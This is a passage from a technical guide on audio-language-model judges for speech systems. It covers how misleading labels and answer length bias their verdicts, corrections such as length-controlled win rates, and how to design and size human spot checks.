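| Qwen3-Omni-Instruct | 35% | 0% |
| GPT-Audio | 29% | 0% |
| Voxtral Small | 17% | 0% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Thinking | 13% | 5% |

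Every judge did worse than with the audio alone. Gemini 3 Flash could often recognise the emotion without the text, but it usually changed its correct answer when the text contradicted it.

Wrong language labels had much less effect. Given the audio and a wrong label, four judges still named the right language at least 97% of the time. The paper attributes this to their ability to recognise the language from the audio. But the description included a transcript, which also reveals the language, and Gemini 3 Flash rejected every wrong label even without the audio. The result is good evidence that judges can reject a label they can check, but they may have checked it against the transcript rather than the audio.

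Where the label appears in the prompt also matters, especially for scoring with criteria. In a separate test, GPT-Audio repeated a wrong emotion label 45% of the time when the label came after the question and 99% when it was a hint in the scoring criteria. Audio Flamingo 3 repeated a wrong language label 7% of the time when the label came before the question and 89% when it was in the criteria.

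A criterion such as "responds to the user's sadness" gives the judge a label for the user's emotion as well as a standard for the reply. If the user was actually angry, the judge may reward the wrong reply. Developers can test for this by putting wrong emotion labels in the criteria for a sample of recordings and checking whether the judge favors replies that fit those labels.

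## How can length bias be reduced?

Swapping the order of two answers does not reduce length bias, because the longer answer is longer in either position. The best-developed remedy, which comes from text judging, is a statistical adjustment that estimates how often a system would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published tests of this adjustment, matched answer lengths, or length limits with an audio judge.

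Researchers seem to have measured only one length correction on an audio judge, an instruction in the prompt. Huo and colleagues told Gemini 3.1 Pro to avoid position bias and not to let length influence it. Its preference for the more detailed of two sentences with the same meaning fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.5%. The instruction may also have addressed the wrong bias, since the judges in that study responded more to richer wording than to duration.

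### Length-controlled win rates

The adjustment comes from Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a system's written answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline. They first fit a model that predicts the judge's verdicts from three things: which system wrote the answer, how the lengths differ, and how hard the instruction is. With σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), as before, the model is:

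P(judge prefers the system) = σ(θ + φ × tanh(d / s) + ψ × γ)

- θ is the system's general advantage over the baseline.
- d is the length of the system's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of these differences.
- φ is how strongly length affects the verdicts on this system.
- γ is how hard the instruction is for the baseline, and ψ is how much that matters for this system.

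The function tanh keeps the length term between −φ and φ, so the first 50 extra words count for more than the next 50. The instruction term makes the other estimates more precise. If a baseline is weak at coding, for example, its losses on coding questions would add noise to those estimates without this term.

The second step is to set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all instructions:

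length-controlled win rate = 100 × average of σ(θ + ψ × γ)

The adjusted score still behaves like a win rate. The baseline scores 50% against itself, and swapping the two systems turns 60% into 40%. The adjustment uses only the existing verdicts and the lengths of the answers, so it needs no extra calls to the judge.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose that θ = −0.2, φ = 0.8 and s = 40 words, and that the benchmark has only three instructions:

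| Length difference | Length term | Instruction term | Predicted win rate | With length term set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +40 words | +0.61 | +0.3 | 67.0% | 52.5% |
| +80 words | +0.77 | 0 | 63.9% | 45.0% |
| −20 words | −0.37 | −0.3 | 29.5% | 37.8% |
| Average | | | 53.5% | 45.1% |

The system seems to beat the baseline, but its lead is due to length according to the model's estimates, and its adjusted win rate is below 50%. On the third instruction, the system gave the shorter answer, so the adjustment raises its win rate there.

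### How well it works for text

To test the method, Dubois and colleagues asked the same systems for concise, standard and verbose answers. A good measure of quality shouldn't change much with this request. These are the win rates of three of the six systems when their answers were concise and when they were verbose:

| System | Raw, concise | Raw, verbose | Length-controlled, concise | Length-controlled, verbose |
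|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Preview (the baseline) | 22.9% | 64.3% | 41.9% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 24.4% | 18.2% | 30.3% |

The adjustment removed almost all of the effect for Mixtral but much less of it for Claude 2.1, which could still gain 12 points by giving verbose answers instead of concise ones.

Length control also raised the benchmark's Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote, from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 systems. The increase is not quite significant (p = 0.07). Arena voters also favor long answers, so a real increase would suggest that the judge's length bias was stronger than theirs.

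Developers can exploit the adjustment too. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. This useless system had a raw win rate of 3.7% but a length-controlled win rate of 25.9%, because the adjustment attributed its losses to the shortness of its answers. A penalty on large values of φ, now part of the method, reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%.

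If a system's answers are always much longer than the baseline's, its length term is nearly the same for every instruction, so the data can't separate φ from θ. The penalty then tends to attribute the advantage to the system itself rather than to the length of its answers. The method works best when a system's answers are sometimes longer than the baseline's and sometimes shorter.

### Adapting the adjustment to speech

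A speech version of this adjustment has to specify whether length means words or seconds. In the earlier example, the first answer has 60 words and lasts 20 seconds, while the second has 50 words and lasts 25 seconds. If the judge generally favours longer answers, adjusting for words would lower the first answer's chances, and adjusting for seconds would raise them.

The evidence so far suggests that length bias comes more from extra words than from longer duration. The judges that Huo and colleagues tested on pairs still preferred the richer sentence 70% of the time on average when silence made the other recording equally long. UniSRM, a specialised judge, strongly penalised the added silence, which raised its preference for the richer sentence from 85% to 95%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference fell from 66% to 54%, so duration may matter for some judges.

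The model that corrects for length could include a separate term for speaking rate. Duration is the number of words divided by the rate, so any two of these determine the third, and their effects could not be reliably separated if all three were included. Word count and rate seem the most useful pair. The correction would then set only the word-count term to zero and keep the rate term, because a comfortable pace is part of good delivery and a judge may be right to reward it.

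The small size of speech benchmarks is a bigger obstacle. The model has three parameters for each system and one for each instruction. With 128 systems, AlpacaEval has about 87 comparisons per parameter. SpeakBench, with 12 systems compared against a baseline on 82 instructions, has about 8. One solution is to estimate a single length effect for all systems, which assumes that extra length affects the judge equally for every system. This would also help with a system that is always wordy, because the other systems' answers would determine the length effect.

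Arenas for text already do this when they turn votes into ratings. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI Arena*, had ten AI agents each train a chat model, and people then voted on pairs of anonymous answers. Leaving out similar terms for headings, lists and bold text, their formula is:

P(A beats B) = σ(ln(10) × (R_A − R_B) / 400 + c × L)

R_A and R_B are the ratings, and c is the shared length effect. L is the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum, then standardised, so answers of 60 and 30 words give the same L as answers of 600 and 300. This may suit speech better than the raw difference in word count, since spoken replies can range from a few words to a minute or more.

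Even a shared effect takes many votes to estimate. In the first round, with 795 votes, c was 0.17, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.37, which includes zero. In the second, with 1,096 votes, c was 0.39, with an interval from 0.24 to 0.56. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) applies a similar adjustment to a French arena.

The closest example in speech is Voice Showdown, an arena run by Scale AI. *Voice Showdown* (Gosai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes blind comparisons of 11 models within real users' conversations. VentureBeat's *Scale AI launches Voice Showdown* reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash Audio and GPT-4o Audio tied for first place among the models that answer in speech. After an adjustment for length and formatting, GPT-4o Audio scored 1,102 and Gemini 1,075, which corresponds to GPT-4o Audio winning about 54% of their direct comparisons. This shows that the adjustment can change a speech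 leaderboard, but because people cast the votes, it doesn't show how well the adjustment would correct an audio judge.

### Comparing answers of similar length

A simpler remedy is to count only the pairs in which both answers are about the same length. This needs no statistical model, but it discards data, and a system whose answers are always much longer than the baseline's would have no pairs left. The remaining pairs may also be unrepresentative. For example, if a system gives short answers only to easy questions, its score will depend mostly on those questions.

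A variant keeps all the pairs and averages two win rates, one for pairs where the system's answer is longer and one for pairs where it is shorter. In tests by Dubois and colleagues, its correlation with Chatbot Arena was 0.95, barely above the raw win rate's 0.94. It was also very easy to exploit. The truncation trick raised the win rate by 40.8 points, compared with 8.5 for length control, because a few good answers could make up an entire group and so count for half the score.

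*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) instead changes the baseline. Its method, AdapAlpaca, stores baseline answers of different lengths for each instruction and picks one from the same length range as the system's answer. This keeps every pair, but the baseline now changes with the length of the system's answer. If a system rambles for 400 words, its answer is compared with a baseline that was also made to fill 400 words, so the rambling may never lower its score. For speech, the developer would also have to record every baseline answer in the same voice and at the same pace.

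### Giving every system the same limit

Developers can also control length before judging begins by telling all systems how long their answers should be, but models often miss the target. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* asked four language models to summarise 200 news articles at a tenth of the original length. The best model got 60% of its first drafts within 10% of the target length, and the worst got 7%.

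The researchers therefore had software count the words in each draft and send it back with the size of the error until it met the target length. Only 4 of the 800 summaries still missed the target after 100 attempts. Before this step, the longer summary won about 74% of comparisons, and winners were on average 13 to 14 words longer than losers. Afterwards, the longer summary won about 57%, and the average gap was about one word.

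The reduction is large, but position bias remained. The study has no human verdicts, so it doesn't show that the judges' choices became more accurate. Repeated rewriting may also have changed what the summaries covered.

A length limit is harder to enforce on a voice assistant. A system that produces speech directly may not be able to revise a draft, and cutting off the recording would penalize it for an unfinished sentence. A limit in seconds also favors systems that speak quickly. A 20-second answer holds 50 words at 150 words a minute and about 67 at 200.

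More fundamentally, a length limit prevents the benchmark from testing whether the assistant's answers are a suitable length. Explaining how to change a tyre takes many more words than telling someone the time. A limit makes most sense when the benchmark measures something else, such as tone of voice.

### Judging content, delivery and sound separately

On SpeakBench, Manakul and colleagues split the judgement into three prompts. One asks only about the content of the answers, one about tone and expressiveness, and one about the clarity and naturalness of the speech. A majority vote then combines the three verdicts. This raised the correlation with the human ranking from 0.846 to 0.912 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.731 to 0.802 for GPT-4o-Audio.

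These gains do not show that length bias decreased. Manakul and colleagues tested length bias only with single prompts, and on the spoken Chatbot Arena data rather than SpeakBench. The ranking could have improved because the judges gave more weight to delivery, even if their preference for length did not change.

A majority vote among the three judges could reduce length bias if only one of them has it, but could increase it if all three do. Suppose that two answers are equally good, that each judge must pick one, and that the judges decide independently. If the content judge picks the longer answer 60% of the time and the other two pick it 50% of the time, the majority picks it 55% of the time. If all three pick it 60% of the time, the majority picks it 65% of the time.

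The second case is a real possibility. The judges that Huo and colleagues tested rated only naturalness or quality, much like the sound judge here, and they still favoured richer wording. The content prompt also covers completeness, which longer answers satisfy more easily. Separate verdicts would still show which of the three judges favours length, but they triple the number of calls. SpeakBench would need 2,952 calls instead of 984, or 5,904 with both orders.

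### Rubrics that penalise padding

A judge that scores answers against a list of criteria can still reward length, even though it has to identify what each answer does well. Most criteria are about whether something is present, and a longer answer has more chances to include it.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) found a clear link between answer length and judges' ratings in medical text. Eight language models answered 620 questions from doctors, then scored and ranked all the answers. The rubric covered accuracy, clinical usefulness, sources, ease of checking and completeness. Among answers to the same question rated by the same judge, and after adjusting for which model wrote each one, an answer twice as long scored 0.59 points higher and ranked 1.31 places better out of eight. In simulated six-turn consultations, doubling the length was associated with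 a gain of 3 places.

Some of this is probably deserved, since completeness was one of the criteria, but it isn't clear how much because Ansari and colleagues had not finished their physician review. The rubric had no criterion against padding, so the result doesn't show that such a criterion would fail.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes earlier work by Mahmoud and colleagues that suggests why one might help. In the rubrics they studied, criteria that reward the presence of something carried 90.2% of the weight, and longer answers met more of them. Criteria that reward the absence of something showed no such link with length.

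A speech rubric could therefore ask whether the answer avoids repeating itself and whether it gets to the point before adding background. One such criterion may not be enough. If a rubric has eight yes-or-no criteria, about as many as Du and colleagues use, and only one penalises padding, a long answer that meets two extra content criteria still scores higher than a concise one. Giving brevity too much weight is also risky, because a judge may count a polite phrase or a helpful repetition as padding.

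### Does the correction remove deserved credit?

The main objection to all these methods is that length and useful detail are correlated. If a system wins because its longer answers contain a necessary warning, the regression attributes those wins to length. Setting the length term to zero then removes credit for the warning as well as for any padding.

Experiments by Hu and colleagues suggest that controlling for length can remove credit for useful detail. GPT-4 as a judge favored long answers mainly for the information in them, and an answer pasted three times in a row lost to the original. They then prompted GPT-4 to write answers that were detailed, relevant and logical. People preferred these to its ordinary answers 66.7% of the time. The judge's raw win rate was close to that, at 70.2%, but the length-controlled rate was 49.4%, which would mean the detailed answers were no better than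 the ordinary ones. Length control also overrated very concise answers, giving them a win rate of 35.2% when people preferred them only 10.8% of the time.

People may also overvalue length, so the human figures aren't necessarily correct. But a gap of 17 to 24 points is too large to dismiss, and the method should produce such a gap if longer answers tend to contain more information. Corrections built into a model's training have caused similar problems. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a study of two such methods for reward models, which score answers during training. Both methods weakened the link between score and length, but they made the models less accurate overall and more than doubled their failures on questions where people preferred the longer answer. *One Bias After Another* found that models trained on data meant to remove a bias toward long answers sometimes preferred a short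 wrong answer to a correct one.

The usual reply is to publish both the raw and adjusted rankings, as Huang and colleagues do. In their first round, NVIDIA's own chat model led the best agent-trained model by 1,182 to 1,161 in the raw ratings, but by only 1,095 to 1,094 after adjustment. Readers who like thorough, well-formatted answers can use the raw ratings, and those who care only about other qualities can use the adjusted ones. Arena.ai, a large public leaderboard based on human votes, has shown the adjusted ranking by default since May 2025.

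Comparing raw and length-adjusted rankings doesn't settle which is right when they disagree, and even the adjusted ranking can favor longer answers. In the second round of *RSI Arena*, the agent DeepSeek V4.1 Flash used people's votes to retrain its model, whose typical answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens. The model's adjusted rating rose from 207 points below NVIDIA's model to 35 points below. The model may have earned this gain if its short answers were inadequate, but the adjustment may also have failed to account for such a large change in length.

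A developer who wants to predict what listeners will choose could replace the judge's length effect with the one found in human verdicts on the same pairs, rather than setting it to zero. In the invented example above, the judge's φ was 0.8. If the human value were 0.5, the system's win rate would be 50.4%, between the raw 53.5% and the fully adjusted 45.1%. This method would also suit a judge like Gemini 2.5 Pro, which favoured length less than listeners did in MTalk-Bench. Full length control would move its verdicts even further from the listeners' choices.

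## What can human spot checks catch?

A human spot check compares a sample of the judge's verdicts with those of people who hear the same answers. It can catch mistakes that an order swap misses, such as picking the worse answer in both orders, and it can show whether the judge favours long answers more than listeners do. A hundred pairs are enough to show that a judge is often wrong, but measuring a length bias of two or three points takes thousands of pairs. A larger check won't reveal a bias that the listeners share with the judge.

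### Running a check

Listeners should hear the audio without knowing which systems produced the answers or what the judge decided. The order of the pairs, and of the answers within each pair, should be random. Listeners also need the same question and tie rule as the judge. If the judge can declare a tie and the listeners can't, every tie the judge declares counts as a disagreement.

Chandra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe such a check in detail in *A Benchmark for Controllable Speaking-Style Captioning in Audio-Language Models*. For each clip, fifteen people listened to the audio, read two descriptions of the speaking style and chose the better one. Eight extra trials had a known correct answer, and the researchers excluded two people who got fewer than six of these right. The other 13 all judged the same 100 pairs. The automated judges were three text models, which compared each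 description with written data about the clip rather than with the audio, so the results don't carry over to audio judges, although most of the design does.

Listeners can have a position bias too, but they may remember a pair if they hear it in both orders. Researchers can instead play each pair in one order to half the listeners and in the reverse order to the other half, then measure whether the group favours one position.

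Researchers also need a rule for handling careless votes. Du and colleagues used a script to flag votes whose written reasons conflicted with the instructions or concerned something irrelevant, such as an accent. Experts then removed low-effort entries, such as repeated text. It is safest to set these rules before comparing any votes with the judge's verdicts, because researchers may otherwise discard votes for disagreeing with the judge.

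### Which pairs to check

A random sample of pairs gives a fair estimate of overall agreement, but it may contain few of the pairs on which bias matters most. A developer can therefore add pairs that are nearly tied, differ greatly in length, or received a different verdict when the order of the responses changed.

On locked pairs, where the judge picks the same position in both orders, it agrees with any listener who names a winner exactly half the time. The listeners' votes are still useful because they distinguish serious failures, where the judge missed a clear winner, from pairs where the two answers were nearly equal.

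Extra pairs distort the overall figure unless the developer weights each group by its share of all pairs. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which each pair belongs to one group only:

| Group | Share of all pairs | Pairs checked | Agreement with listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-ties | 15% | 100 | 60% |
| Large length gap | 15% | 100 | 70% |
| All others | 70% | 100 | 90% |

The plain average is 73.3%, but the weighted average is 0.15 × 60% + 0.15 × 70% + 0.70 × 90% = 82.5%. The weighted estimate has a margin of error of about 4.6 points, slightly wider than the 4.3 points of a random sample of 300. But a random sample would include only about 45 near-ties, so its margin for that group would be about 14 points, compared with 10 here.

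Chandra, Sharma and colleagues also oversampled near-ties. They grouped the pairs by the gap between the scores that the judges had given the two descriptions, leaving out one pair with equal scores:

| Gap between the judges' scores | Pairs | Agreement with the listeners' majority |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 15 | 73.3% |
| Second | 20 | 80.0% |
| Third | 24 | 87.5% |
| Fourth | 25 | 92.0% |
| Largest | 15 | 93.3% |

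Overall agreement was 85.9%, but it would probably be higher if the pairs were reweighted to match the full benchmark, which has a smaller share of near-ties. Agreement rose steadily with the score gap, which suggests that a small gap is a useful warning that a verdict may be wrong. The groups are small, though, and a test for a trend across them gives p ≈ 0.05. Du and colleagues similarly found that audio judges agreed closely with people when two systems were far apart and much less when they were close.

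### How many pairs are enough?

For a random sample of n pairs and an agreement rate p, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The margin of error is largest when the agreement rate is 50%, where it is about 10 points with 100 pairs and about 5 with 400. At 80% agreement, the margins are about 8 and 4 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs at any agreement rate.

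Comparing two rates is much harder. In MTalk-Bench, Qwen-Omni-Turbo picked the longer answer 58.6% of the time and listeners did so 56.5% of the time. If the judge and the listeners hear separate samples, the number of judgements needed from each is:

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The constant 7.85 corresponds to 95% confidence and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For these two rates, n is about 8,700. MTalk-Bench has 1,602 human comparisons and about 1,500 from each audio judge, which is enough to reliably detect a difference of about 5 points.

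Fewer judgements are needed if the judge and the listeners hear the same pairs. Only the pairs on which they disagree can then contribute to the difference. If D is the share of such pairs and d is the difference between the two rates, the formula becomes:

n = 7.85 × (D − d²) / d²

If two sets of judgments on the same pairs disagree on 20% of them, detecting a 2.1-point difference takes about 3,550 pairs, instead of 8,700 in each of two separate samples. A check of 400 shared pairs could detect a difference of about 6 points, compared with 10 points for two separate samples of 400 each.

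Suppose the judge and the listeners disagree on 80 of 400 pairs, and the judge picks the longer answer in 50 of these and the shorter one in 30. It therefore chooses the longer answer 5 percentage points more often than the listeners do ((50 − 30) / 400). If the judge and the listeners favored length equally, a split this uneven would be unlikely (p ≈ 0.03).

A spot check needs many pairs, even if several listeners judge each one. Chandra, Sharma and colleagues collected 1,300 votes on only 100 pairs, so the 95% interval for their 85.9% figure runs from 77.8% to 91.9%. One vote on each of 1,300 different pairs would give a margin of error of two or three percentage points, but a single vote is a less reliable reference. If one listener matches the consensus on 80% of pairs, a judge that always matches the consensus will agree with that listener only 80% of the time. A sensible compromise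 is to use one listener for most pairs and several for the near-ties.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two people who flip coins will agree on half of all pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa (κ) is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Chance agreement depends on how often each rater gives each verdict. If each rater gives two verdicts equally often, it is 50%, so 85.9% agreement gives κ = (0.859 − 0.5) / 0.5, or about 0.72. Fleiss' kappa applies the same idea to a group of raters.

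Raw agreement rates can be hard to compare without correcting for chance agreement. Ge and colleagues report that SageLM, their trained judge, agrees with human evaluators 82.79% of the time. That rate would give a kappa of 0.66 if there were two equally common verdicts and 0.74 if there were three.

Kappa can still miss a length bias, depending on how researchers label the verdicts. Suppose listeners choose the longer answer in 80% of pairs, the order of the answers is random, and a judge always picks the longer one. Agreement is 80%. If the labels are "first" and "second", chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.6, which looks respectable. If the labels are "longer" and "shorter", chance agreement is 80% and kappa is 0. Researchers can calculate both kappas from the same listener verdicts.

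A judge's kappa also needs a human kappa measured the same way for comparison. In the captioning study, any two of the 13 listeners agreed on 67.3% of pairs on average, a kappa of about 0.35. The panel of judges had a kappa of 0.72, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the panel's kappa measures agreement with the listeners' majority rather than agreement between individuals.

A fairer comparison is how often an average listener matched the majority. The published pairwise agreement implies a rate of at most about 81%, even counting the listener's own vote as part of the majority. The panel matched the majority 85.9% of the time, so it was about as good a guide to the majority as an average listener, and perhaps better.

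### What the existing studies can support

Human studies of speech judges differ in how they chose their material, which limits what each can show:

| Study | Material | People | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manakul and colleagues, SpeakBench | 508 comparisons | 4 | Random pairs of systems, covering all 82 instructions |
| Du and colleagues, arena | 1,602 comparisons kept | 213 before filtering | Systems with the closest ratings |
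| *ParaPairAudioBench* | 250 pairs, each judged by all raters | 6 | 50 per criterion, with ties, wording and slots balanced |
| Chiang and colleagues | 80 answers from voice systems per task, scored one at a time | 4 per task | Four systems on 20 prompts |

The SpeakBench judgements average about 6.5 for each of the 78 pairs of systems. That is enough for an overall ranking, but too few to settle which of two similar systems is better. The arena focuses more on pairs of similar systems, so its agreement rates are likely to be lower than on randomly chosen pairs, and a developer shouldn't read them as an average for the whole leaderboard.

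In *ParaPairAudioBench*, the six raters had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.67 overall but only 0.365 for age. On the age pairs, they matched the correct label 52.7% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 56.5%. The paper concludes that Gemini slightly surpassed people, but the evidence for this is weak. The human figure comes from 300 ratings of only 50 pairs, so its margin of error is between 6 points, if all the ratings were independent, and 14 points, if the raters all made the same mistakes. Across all criteria, the five model judges trailed the raters by an average of 32 points, which is far too much to be due to sampling error.

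Chiang and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but they used only 80 answers per task. With that many answers, a single correlation of 0.64 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.49 to 0.75, so Gemini's small lead over the human figure of 0.596 means little. Gemini also had an advantage because its score combined five outputs, while each person rated an answer once. GPT-4o-audio reached only 0.355 with the same procedure, so Gemini's good result does not apply to audio judges in general.

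A judge's scores can also correlate well with people's while being consistently too generous. On the role-playing dialogues, Gemini's average style scores were 0.6 to 1.0 points higher than people's for every system and for the human recordings. For GPT-4o-audio's dialogues, Gemini gave an average of 4.34 out of 5 and people gave 3.39. This has little effect on a ranking, but it would matter to a developer who wanted every answer to score at least 4.

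### Combining a few human verdicts with many from the judge

A spot check can do more than grade the judge, because a developer can also use it to correct a win rate. The method is a standard one from survey statistics, and machine learning researchers use a version of it called prediction-powered inference. The judge compares all the pairs, listeners hear a random sample of them, and the corrected win rate is:

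corrected win rate = H + λ × (J_all − J_sample)

H is the system's win rate according to the listeners, J_sample is its win rate according to the judge on the same pairs, and J_all is its win rate according to the judge on all pairs. The weight λ sets how much the judge's verdicts count, and its best value is close to the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the listeners'.

Suppose the judge compares 2,000 pairs and gives a system a win rate of 58%. On a random sample of 200 of those pairs, the judge gives it 59% and human listeners give it 54%. If the judge and the listeners disagree on 20% of the sampled pairs, the correlation between their verdicts is about 0.6. The corrected win rate is then 54% + 0.6 × (58% − 59%) = 53.4%, so the judge had overstated the system's lead.

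The correction works whether the judge's error comes from position, length or anything else, as long as the sample is random. If the sample includes extra near-ties or extra pairs with large length gaps, all three averages need the weights described above.

The correction saves more listening when the judge agrees with listeners more often. The margin of error is 6.9 points with 200 human verdicts alone and 5.7 points with the correction. About 300 human verdicts alone would give the same 5.7-point margin, so the 2,000 judge verdicts replace only about 100 human ones. They would replace about 540 if the judge disagreed with listeners on only 5% of pairs.

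The correction also applies to one system at a time. Length bias affects wordy and brief systems differently, so subtracting the same average error from every system wouldn't fix the ranking. Checking 200 comparisons with the baseline for each of SpeakBench's 12 systems would take 2,400 human verdicts, nearly five times as many as the benchmark collected. The benchmark has only 82 instructions, so reaching 200 verdicts per system would also require new instructions or several listeners per pair.

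### When agreement is misleading

A spot check compares the judge with human listeners, so it can't reveal a preference they share, such as one for longer answers. Correcting the win rate doesn't remove that preference, because the corrected figure estimates what listeners would choose. To look for a shared length bias, researchers need to test padded answers or ask listeners a different question, such as whether the last part of the answer was worth hearing.

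High agreement doesn't prove that the judge used the audio either. The judges in the captioning study matched the listeners' majority on 85.9% of pairs without receiving any sound. In *Hearing Between the Lines*, Chandra, Miller and colleagues gave a text model a written description of each recording's acoustic features, and that model agreed with human raters more than audio models did. An audio judge could rely on the transcript or copy a label in its prompt. *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts* therefore recommends a separate shortcut test for each combination of model and set-up.

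One such test is to run the judge again on the checked pairs with transcripts instead of audio. If agreement with the listeners stays the same, the audio added nothing measurable. Another is to compare pairs that have the same words with pairs that have different words, as *ParaPairAudioBench* does. These are the accuracies for speaking style:

| Judge | Same words | Different words |
|---|---|---|
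| Human listeners | 86.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.8% | 36.6% |
| SpeechJudge-7B | 65.6% | 21.5% |

Missed ties seem to explain most of the drop, although the benchmark's explanation is that the judges rely on words. SpeechJudge-7B recognised only 1.7% of the style ties but was right on 65.6% of the same-word pairs, so most of those pairs can't have been ties. The published rates also imply that only a quarter of the style pairs have the same words. If none of the same-word pairs are ties, Gemini was right on about 74% of the different-word pairs that weren't ties, a drop of about 10 points instead of 47.

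A spot check that used only same-word pairs would have made Gemini look almost as good as people, mainly because it would have left out the ties.
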